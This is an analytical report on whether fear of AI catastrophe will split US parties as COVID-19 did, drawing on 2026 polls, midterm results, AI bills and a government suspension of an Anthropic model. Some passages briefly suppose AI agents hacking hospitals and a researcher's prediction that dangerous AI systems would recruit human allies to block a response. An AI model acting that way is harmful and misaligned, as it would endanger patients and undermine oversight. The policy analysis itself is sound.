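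Republicans were not united behind Trump either. According to Stone, Bannon joined Sanders out of concern for American workers, and The Straits Times reported that both men were calling for federal action. On the right, The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) presented fear of AI as shared by both sides. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from the progressive site Common Dreams, presented the same poll in much the same way.

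The skeptics did not all back Trump either. Prospect objected to the alarm because AI companies benefit from a story in which their products are almost too powerful to control. The magazine cited the linguist Emily Bender, a long-standing critic of the industry, who complained that news coverage treated industry insiders as the only experts. Conservative voters in 2026 could hear prominent people on their own side, including Bannon, argue for AI rules, although he held no office and had far fewer followers than Trump.

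### Worry by party in September and October

Several pollsters interviewed Americans during or soon after these events. The table gives their main results by party.

| Poll | Interviews, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Pause development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
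| AP-NORC | Published before the election | AI is developing "too fast" | About 75% | About 50% | About +25 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | +16 |
| | | High risk that AI leads to human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| | | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | +26 |

The Politico figures compare people by 2024 presidential vote, so they leave out nonvoters. The Economist/YouGov figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the AP-NORC figures from the Los Angeles Times, and the ABC figures from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The ABC poll is probably the most reliable of these on party differences, because it interviewed 2,545 adults from a panel recruited at random. Reuters reported only national results for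 its September poll, in which 55% said it would be good to slow AI development and 13% said it would be bad.

Democrats were more worried in every poll, but the size of the gap depended on which answers counted as worry. Politico's pollsters asked people to rate the risk that AI might destroy humanity. On both the left and the right, 17% thought it almost certain. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 72% on the left and 61% on the right, a gap of 11 points. In the ABC poll, the gap was 16 points when only people who saw a "high risk" were counted.

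Some worries divided the parties much more than others. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. But majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, eliminate many jobs or leave people unable to make their own decisions. Inequality was a partisan subject long before AI, so people may have based their answers partly on their usual politics. Hacking had no such history, and the Hugging Face attack had just made that risk vivid.

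The 24-point gap over whether AI's risks are very serious is close to the 26-point gap Pew found in March 2020 over the danger of the virus. But only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026, while a bare majority called the virus a major threat by late March 2020. The two gaps are only roughly comparable, because "very serious" and "major threat" are answers of different strength.

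### Fear of extinction, 2023 to 2026

The best evidence on whose views changed comes from a question YouGov has asked since 2023 about how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people by ideology rather than party, so the gap here is the liberal share minus the conservative share.

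| Year | Liberals concerned | Conservatives concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| Change | +19 | −1 | +20 |

Liberals account for 19 of the 20 points. Conservatives were as worried about extinction in 2026 as they had been in 2023, but conservative Republicans had become less concerned when Pew asked about AI in daily life. The two results are compatible, because someone can become more comfortable using AI at work without becoming any more or less worried that it might end humanity.

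YouGov's article was online by 15 September, one day after Trump's posts. Few if any of the interviews can have come after the posts, so the posts can't explain the gap. But some interviews may have followed Coxon's resignation on 8 September, so part of the rise in liberals' concern could be a reaction to that week's news. Figures for only two years can't show whether that concern rose steadily or jumped.

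The question also doesn't distinguish people who think extinction is likely from people who are concerned because it would be terrible, however unlikely. If liberals had become readier to express concern about anything connected with AI and its owners, their reported concern would have risen even if they thought extinction no more likely than before. The ABC poll asked directly about the size of the risk, and only 40% of Democrats said it was high.

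Just before Trump's posts, in early September, the gap between liberals and conservatives in the YouGov series was 17 points. A month later, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the ABC poll was 16 points. This comparison gives no sign of a sudden split, but it is a weak test of Trump's effect because the questions differ and ideology usually divides people more sharply than party does. The gap by party was probably smaller than 17 points in early September, so it could have grown to 16.

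Answers to other repeated poll questions changed gradually across the whole public. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI had a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be chance. An Associated Press poll described by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The share among Democrats had been about half in 2025.

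Leaders may still have affected opinion before the alarm. Trump had opposed AI regulation since 2025 and made American leadership in AI a goal, and the heads of large technology companies had moved closer to him. This would explain why liberals became more negative about AI during his second term better than the events of September do. Pew's figures complicate this explanation, because Democrats' concern had already risen steeply under Biden, when Republicans' concern was also rising.

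### Support for rules

Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation in October. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough, a 26-point gap. Answering meant judging the government under Trump, so some Republicans who wanted rules may have been reluctant to criticize him. In June, the AI Policy Institute avoided this problem by asking about particular measures, and found gaps of 5 points or less on most of the main ones.

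The polls can't show that the alarm widened the gap from about 5 points to 26, because they had different samples and questions, and the institute's wording probably encouraged agreement. The April 2025 poll, in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict regulation, is a better comparison, though still a loose one. If the two questions measured roughly the same thing, Republican support for rules did not change in 18 months, while Democratic support rose by 14 points.

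People were more divided over pausing AI development than over testing models. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause and 40% wanted to continue, while 58% of people on the left wanted to pause and 28% wanted to continue. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's explanation that Trump's voters in particular prioritized staying ahead of other countries, including China. In the AP-NORC poll too, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries like China and to grow the economy, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

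The parties therefore disagreed less about whether AI was dangerous than about what the country should give up to reduce the danger. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was highly important, and 73% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the world. People can give those answers without accepting any particular sacrifice. A politician could turn many Republicans who supported safety against a specific rule by arguing that it would help China, and Trump was already making that argument.

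### Trust in the parties

In the autumn of 2026, neither party was widely trusted on AI. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle it, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. The two parties had been roughly level in April, so Democrats may have gained slightly.

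In the ABC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, including 92% of Democrats. Among Republicans who identified with MAGA, 80% approved, while other Republicans were evenly split, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so about two-thirds of the party approved overall, compared with the more than 90% who approved of his handling of COVID-19 in the spring of 2020.

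Trump's approval among Republicans on AI was therefore low for him, and about half of the Republicans outside his core following had rejected his position within a month. But his core following may matter more in a primary election, where a Republican member of Congress who had voted for strict AI rules would have to explain the vote to the 80%.

Trust in government to regulate AI differs from trust in a party, and it seems to depend on who is president. In 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, according to The Washington Times. Democrats wanted more regulation from a government they didn't trust to do it, while many Republicans trusted the government but thought it should do more.

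### What the midterms can show

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and Trump's approval had hit a record low in ABC's polling that autumn, so Democrats might well have won without any alarm over AI.

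Observers disagreed about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, helped Democrats in key races. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the issues he tested and that only 1% of voters named it as what drove their vote. But when he asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

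CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the CBS exit poll called data centers a major factor in their vote. Both this finding and Buchanan's can be right despite their apparent conflict, because a voter who puts the cost of living first and worries about electricity bills can call data centers a major factor without choosing AI as the main reason for voting. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were mostly angry that the world seemed to be slipping out of their control, not about any one thing that AI was doing.

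The clearest results came from local ballots, where voters sided with opponents of data centers in 40 of 41 contests. However, 21 of the measures were in Ohio, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of the country.

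Opposition to local data centers crossed party lines, although Trump strongly supported building them. In the October ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a new one in their community. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans were also opposed, but most of those opponents still voted for Republican candidates. Some Democrats made the issue central to their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas. Bauer was already describing opposition to data centers as a Democratic strategy. If other Republicans came to agree, that opposition could become a sign of party identity, but by November most Republican voters had not treated it as one.

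Opinion on data centers is also a poor guide to opinion on catastrophic risk, because people mostly object to their noise, land use and demand for water and power. But some of the opposition is a demand for rules on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% of voters preferred banning a local data center to allowing one with no rules on its AI, but 38% preferred the ban when the data center's AI had to meet safety standards. Those standards also included job protections such as retraining, so the drop may not reflect concern about safety alone.

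The AI industry had tried to win allies in both parties. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors included OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used one affiliate to support Democrats and another to support Republicans. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). After that, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The Intercept concluded that the networks had cut back once they saw how the public felt about data centers and AI. The groups campaigning for stricter rules also had wealthy donors.

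## Where does the comparison with COVID-19 break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because pandemic measures changed nearly everyone's daily life, while most of the AI rules before Congress in late 2026 would bind only a small number of developers. That should slow a party split over AI. Other differences could speed it up, especially the fact that the worst harms from AI are still predictions, so a politician can call them a hoax without the next week's figures proving him wrong. A split within months is likely if an AI crisis leads to rules that ordinary people notice every day and the leader of one party tells supporters to reject them.

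### Krakovna's early comparison

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that unless institutions improved, a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years, might not be much safer than a sudden one. A slow takeoff gives governments time to learn from smaller accidents, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most governments had wasted them. They could have learned from SARS. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment. Many people still called the danger overblown in March 2020.

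Krakovna called the argument fairly speculative, and it is about how well governments work rather than how parties divide. But one researcher who replied to her predicted that AI risk would become politicized and that dangerous AI systems would easily find human allies to help block a response.

Other researchers questioned the analogy. One noted that most institutions took about two months to act in 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if there were years to decide about AI. The same researcher argued that people can avoid deploying a dangerous AI system but can't stop every new disease from appearing. Another thought AI's effects would be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it took months of data to show that COVID-19 was worse than flu. Krakovna answered that people with harmless robots at home might take them as proof that worries about AI were overblown.

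She also expected people who urged early action to seem panicked. House Speaker Mike Johnson, arguing against emergency legislation in September 2026, said, "We don't need everybody to panic right now" (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*, citing CNBC).

### Rules for developers, and no mask

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, describes several that would apply only to developers. The FRONTIER Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require them to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Neither bill would require anything of ordinary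 people, so neither is likely to provoke the reactance that researchers found in some people who imagined a vaccine mandate.

Politicians of both parties have supported rules of this kind. By November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported that the Kill Switch Act also had support from both. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that during the September alarm the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as AI-designed biological weapons. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). However, politicians risk little by co-sponsoring a bill, and none of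 these bills had become law.

Some of the bills could also affect users in an emergency by switching off AI they rely on. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", and the Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 48% of voters said they used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June. As people depend more on AI, rules for developers will feel more like rules for everyone.

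Any partisan split over AI would probably also form more slowly, because there is no visible marker like the mask. A mask could show strangers which side a person was on, but people can't see whether a stranger favors independent AI audits, so they have fewer chances to learn how their own side behaves.

Ivermectin became a partisan marker without being visible, though, and using or avoiding chatbots might too. In the October ABC poll, 57% of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them. A label could also become a marker. In September the Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism", naming the charitable movement from which many AI safety researchers and donors come. Few voters probably know the term, so it is a weaker marker than a mask.

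### Predicted harm and divided experts

In 2020 Americans could follow the number of COVID-19 cases and deaths every day. The parties still divided over the danger. But Barbalat and Franck found that people in Republican areas moved about less when deaths rose, so visible harm made some people more cautious despite their politics.

There is no such count for the worst AI harms. Johnson told reporters that by "hoax" Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. No one can disprove that claim until the ten years are over. Trump also wrote that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had warned about climate change. A Republican who already dismisses climate predictions can reject AI predictions for the same reason, which should speed up a split.

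The October poll partly supports this view. Majorities of both parties feared AI hacking, which had just happened, while the parties were divided over extinction. But they were even more divided over economic inequality, which already exists, so old political loyalties matter as well as how visible the harm is.

Experts disagree more about AI than they did about the virus. Most scientists who opposed lockdowns accepted that COVID-19 was killing people, but AI experts dispute whether the worst danger exists, so each party could choose experts who agree with it. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), while the linguist Emily Bender criticized news coverage of such warnings.

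Still, the scientific dispute had not become a party dispute by late 2026, because the skeptics included critics of the industry as well as allies of Trump. AI also has no agency like the CDC whose mistakes could become one party's grievance. Voters in the Fox News poll were split on who should regulate AI: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president.

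### Developers' warnings and campaign money

Unlike the coronavirus, AI is a commercial product, and leaders of the industry that sells it are warning about it. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September. A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027 over safety concerns, which made his warning harder to dismiss as advertising. Musk also has influence with Republicans. He spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, about half of it to support Republicans in Texas.

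The warnings also made people suspicious. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, questioned whether the companies' motives were "purely altruistic", and the investor Brad Gerstner accused those raising the alarm of using "hyperbolic scare tactics" to hide a political agenda. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, also distrusted the companies, but concluded that the government should regulate them strictly. Conservatives and progressives can therefore both distrust AI companies but disagree about what to do. The developers' warnings probably slowed a split in September by giving Republicans like Thune a reason to act. Suspicion may matter more once the news fades, but there is little evidence on this.

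Masks did not attract campaign spending on the scale that AI has. The two largest political networks focused on AI spent well over $110 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which favors stricter rules and has money from Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Both networks backed Democrats and Republicans, which should slow a split between the parties.

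But the largest individual donors mostly favored one party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. Many Democrats ran against these donors and won, so they have a reason to keep attacking the industry, while the donations give Republicans a reason to defend it. This money probably speeds up a split among politicians.

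The evidence that donations change a politician's position is weaker. Leading the Future's political committee spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he later backed state AI rules that the committee's funders opposed. Money is more useful for stopping bills, because a bill needs 60 Senate votes and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A blocked bill might look like proof of a party split even if most voters in both parties wanted it.

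### China and the data centers

In 2020 Republicans in Congress often blamed China for the virus, but blaming China was not a reason to refuse a mask. Rivalry with China is a direct argument against slowing AI development. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Politicians can use this argument against almost any AI rule, and it was already dividing the parties over a pause.

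The argument that the US must stay ahead of China on AI has had less effect on voters than on politicians. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said after the midterms that "beat China" had not resonated in places where it needed to.

Rivalry with China can also be a reason for rules. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrived in January. In early December lawmakers held two hearings about a relationship of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's, which they feared could have let Beijing obtain more powerful chips. AP reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the case to argue that technology companies can't police themselves. The rivalry is therefore likely to divide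 the parties over a pause but may unite them on chip exports and security testing.

Opposition to data centers is a local complaint that many Republican voters share, and it has no clear equivalent in the pandemic. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create. Some senators may have voted to advance it because it also changes federal permitting rules. So far, opposition to data centers has probably slowed a partisan split over AI, because it gives Republicans a reason unrelated to extinction to want limits on the industry.

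The dispute over data centers could speed up a partisan split over AI if people came to see opposing data centers and supporting AI safety as the same cause. Trump linked them in a single post, grouping people who fear AI with people who dislike data centers. He had also called opponents of data centers "backwards and poor", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Some Democrats link them too. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. Republicans who don't mind a local data center might then oppose AI safety testing as well.

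### How long a crisis lasts

The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 lasted more than three years, until May 2023. Each new measure gave politicians another chance to take sides, and their supporters could change their minds about one measure and still fight over the next. An AI crisis could be much shorter. A company might contain a cyberattack within days, leaving people little time to learn where their party stands. But an AI crisis could also last for years as a series of warnings with no clear end, which would give a split more time to develop.

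Opinion on AI has moved slowly by pandemic standards. In Pew's yearly question about AI in daily life, the balance between the parties shifted by 4 to 10 points a year from 2023 to 2026. The party gap over whether the coronavirus was a major threat grew by 13 points in less than two months in the spring of 2020. The questions differ, and the AI series ends before the alarm, but the contrast roughly shows how much faster opinion moves when a crisis disrupts daily life.

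### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose AI agents break into the networks of 300 hospitals in Republican and Democratic states. For ten days the hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and some patients die. The government orders the developer to shut the model down. Now suppose instead that no attack has happened, but developers report that their newest models could help people build a biological weapon. The government orders them to withdraw their strongest chatbots from the public and check the identity of everyone who uses the rest.

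| Feature | Pandemic measures | Hospital attack | Order on consumer tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of the rule | Almost everyone | Mainly the developer and its customers | Anyone who uses a chatbot |
| What people see of the harm | Daily counts of cases and deaths | Closed emergency rooms | Warnings about something that has not happened |
| How people can show their side | Wearing or refusing a mask | Mostly through what they say | Evading the order or boasting about it |
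| What the first argument is likely to be about | When to reopen | Who was to blame | Whether the danger was real |

After the hospital attack, few politicians would defend leaving the model on. Patients of both parties would have suffered, and the shutdown would do most voters little harm. Trump also left himself room to act when he said in September that the country had to be "a little bit careful," even though he was not going to stop an industry. The closest pandemic parallel is the relief laws of March 2020, which passed almost unanimously.

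In October most Republicans already saw a high risk of AI hacking, so an attack of this kind would confirm a fear that both parties share. The parties would probably divide later, mostly over blame. Democrats could blame the administration for resisting safety rules, and Republicans could blame the developer or, if there were evidence, China. The parties would probably also divide if Democrats proposed pausing all advanced AI development, because a pause would affect much more than the model that caused the harm.

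The consumer order would be much more like the pandemic. Millions of people would lose a tool they used for work or school, and if nothing bad happened afterwards, they could not tell whether the order had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Some would switch to foreign chatbots or run models on their own computers. People could then defy the order and talk about it, as they could by going without a mask. Governors could promise not to help enforce the order, as some banned vaccine mandates.

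Which party opposed the order would depend partly on who issued it. More Republicans than Democrats say AI is good for them, so Republicans would have both a personal and a partisan reason to resist an order from a Democratic president. If Trump issued the same order, some Republicans might accept it, and Democrats might suspect him of punishing a company he disliked.

Something like this happened on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, without giving details of its security concern (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

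Commentators quickly read the order politically. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, wrote that it looked like payback for the company's earlier refusal to loosen its limits on government use. The journalist Ben Smith noted that White House allies were signaling that this was "a culture war issue, not a technical one". According to thezvi, in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called the order "cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was legal warfare or extreme caution about national security.

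The Russian technology site The Geek reported in *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* that Anthropic began to restore access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after it agreed to stronger risk checks and closer cooperation with the government. The episode is a weak test of how the public would react. Fable had been out for only three days when the order came, customers had other chatbots to use, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks. No published poll seems to have compared Democrats' and Republicans' reactions. The episode does show that commentators can turn a restriction on a consumer AI tool into a political argument within a day or two.

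### When a split within months is likely

A party split within months is likely when four conditions hold together:

1. The rule restricts something that many people do in an ordinary week.
2. Most of those people cannot see the harm that the rule would prevent.
3. A national leader tells supporters to reject the rule, or the president who issued it is one the other party deeply distrusts.
4. The rule stays in force for more than a few weeks.

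The third condition seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Canadian parties did not divide much in the spring of 2020, when their leaders agreed on distancing even though the rules disrupted daily life. In September 2026 Trump forcefully opposed AI safety rules, but no new rule had changed what Americans could do, and a month later most Republicans still wanted more regulation. The estimate is rough because it rests mainly on one pandemic and a few months of alarm over AI.

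Few of the leading proposals in December 2026 met the first condition. AP listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules for high-risk models and a kill switch. Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further, but would presumably let people keep the chatbots they already had. An emergency order issued after a frightening warning is therefore more likely than any of these bills to cause a fast split.

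Politicians could still divide before voters do. Democrats disagreed on how far AI regulation should go, and in June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). If they settle on a bill, Trump can veto it, though Sanders told NPR that Trump might yet be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). A veto would push Republicans in Congress to choose between the president and a safety rule when most of their voters support both.

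## What could keep an AI crisis from splitting the parties?

The pandemic evidence best supports sparing ordinary people the burden of emergency rules and having the leaders of both parties back a measure together. Agreeing emergency rules in advance, setting end dates, admitting uncertainty and sharing incident reports are also sensible proposals, but the case for them rests mostly on judgement.

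Several of these ideas appear in the forum post on preventing the politicization of AI safety. Its writer calls them tentative and used language models to find research and draft them. The post draws mainly on subjects that largely escaped party conflict, such as the ozone layer and aviation safety, rather than on COVID-19.

### What reviews of the pandemic recommend

Official reviews recommend some of the same steps for the next pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report made 19 recommendations, including closer parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*).

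In the United States, each party wrote its own review. *Preparing for and Preventing the Next Public Health Emergency* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, criticized the Trump administration's response. Democratic staff wrote it, according to NACCHO's *House Coronavirus Subcommittee Issues and Discusses Final Report*. Republicans led the work on the *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, which criticized lockdowns, vaccine mandates and the World Health Organization.

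| Step | Who recommends it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules prepared in advance | UK inquiry | Plan who will set strategy in a pandemic and who will carry it out |
| | Committee of British MPs | Let Parliament examine draft emergency laws before anyone needs them |
| | House Republicans, 2024 | Have a response team and testing contracts in place |
| Time limits | UK inquiry | Regulations that ministers make without Parliament's prior approval should expire, typically within two months |
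| | House Republicans, 2024 | Keep school closures temporary |
| Sparing individuals | House Republicans, 2024 | Avoid vaccine mandates, and keep life normal for as many people as possible |
| Statements of uncertainty | House Republicans, 2024 | Tell people when a claim is a hypothesis, and admit it if trials disprove it |

These are opinions about what went wrong, and nobody has tested whether following them would narrow a party gap. The agreement on preparation and time limits still deserves some weight, because it spans two countries and several parties.

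### Rules agreed before a crisis

Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, proposes that governments prepare frameworks and agree on red lines before an AI crisis. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), researchers at the RAND think tank, call for emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants British ministers to have the power to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models in a crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. The United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*.

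Agreeing on such rules early could reduce party conflict because neither side knows which party's president will use them. Each has a reason to make the powers in the rules strong enough to work and limited enough to be safe in the other party's hands. That reason is weaker for a crisis that may come before January 2029, while Trump is still in office.

The pandemic is not a good test of this idea, because officials in Britain and the United States had prepared but politicians had not publicly agreed on anything. British officials had drafted a pandemic flu bill before 2020 but never published it, according to Wired-Gov. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in three sitting days. American governments also had plans, which Macedo and Lee argue they set aside.

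Chatham House points to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments responded well partly because regulators and legal frameworks already existed. This is evidence that preparation speeds up action, but not that it reduces party conflict. The main American law that followed, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed with only a handful of Republican votes. Chatham House also thinks that lasting rules more often result from failure than from foresight. The realistic aim may be a bill that both parties have already examined and could pass quickly after an AI disaster.

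### Time limits and review dates

The closest American example is the FRONTIER Act, first sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. An emergency order against a model would expire after 45 days if based on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless renewed, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

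An end date did not prevent a split in 2020. Trump extended his 15-day guidelines once, and the parties divided over reopening before the extension ran out. This is a weak test, because the guidelines were voluntary and governors' orders mattered more. But it suggests that a deadline partly shifts the argument to whether to renew the rule.

The form of the review matters too. Britain's Parliament voted every six months on renewing the Coronavirus Act, but MPs had to accept or reject the whole act, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. An AI law could avoid this by making Congress vote on each emergency power separately. The UK Government agrees that expiry dates can be useful but wants to decide case by case whether to use them, which leaves the choice to whoever is in power during the emergency.

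Majorities of both parties accepted the 2020 closures for about a month, so a 45-day order that took chatbots away from consumers could last longer than bipartisan support for it. An order against one developer's unreleased model probably wouldn't outlast its support, because few voters would notice it.

### Burdens on firms before individuals

The FRONTIER Act would set stricter duties for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, says it focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

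Good evidence from the pandemic supports this approach. In the experiments on imagined mandates, the angriest people were those who didn't want the vaccine and would have had to take it. The early relief laws required almost nothing of ordinary people, and both parties voted for them. But those laws also gave out money, which makes any law easier to support.

A rule that binds companies can still split the parties if its burden falls on individuals. The OSHA vaccine rule legally bound employers, but the burden fell on their workers, and Senate Republicans unanimously opposed it. An AI rule that required developers to check every customer's identity could cause a similar split. Where possible, a government could instead require developers to block dangerous requests, which most users would never make.

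### Public statements of uncertainty

Officials hurt themselves in 2021 by claiming too much for the vaccines, but that doesn't prove that admitting uncertainty would have kept Republicans' trust.

For AI, the forum post proposes standardized safety tests, so that both parties can argue from the same measurements. Test results would help more with questions such as whether a model can hack a hospital than with estimating the chance of human extinction, on which even worried experts disagree. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), the economist James Miller gives humanity a 10% to 40% chance of surviving a superintelligent AI.

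Giving a range like that is more honest than giving a single number, but a politician who calls the danger a hoax could quote it as proof that nobody knows anything. Officials could reduce this risk by separating what they have observed from what they fear, and by saying in advance what evidence would make them lift an order. This advice rests on judgement.

### Joint appearances and conservative voices

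The evidence for joint messages from rival politicians is stronger. In an experiment by Flores and colleagues, plans from a coalition of politicians won broader support than plans from one side. Canada's parties also divided little over distancing while their leaders agreed.

The forum post suggests cross-party statements by experts, bipartisan panels and early briefings for journalists of different political leanings. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made a similar cross-party statement in May 2026. In a joint op-ed, they called for mandatory safety audits and tighter controls on chip exports, and asked both sides to avoid a partisan fight over catastrophic risk, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

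Joint appearances are less likely to work when the participants do not lead their parties. Republican governors who urged caution in 2020 had little effect in strongly conservative counties. Trump called the danger of AI a hoax the day before Steve Bannon shared a platform with Bernie Sanders.

Cooperation in Congress was fragile too. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between the Texas Republican Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill by 29 September, and that Cruz was frustrated that they had no agreed bill. Trump's posts came between the two reports, but an election was also weeks away, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered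 more.

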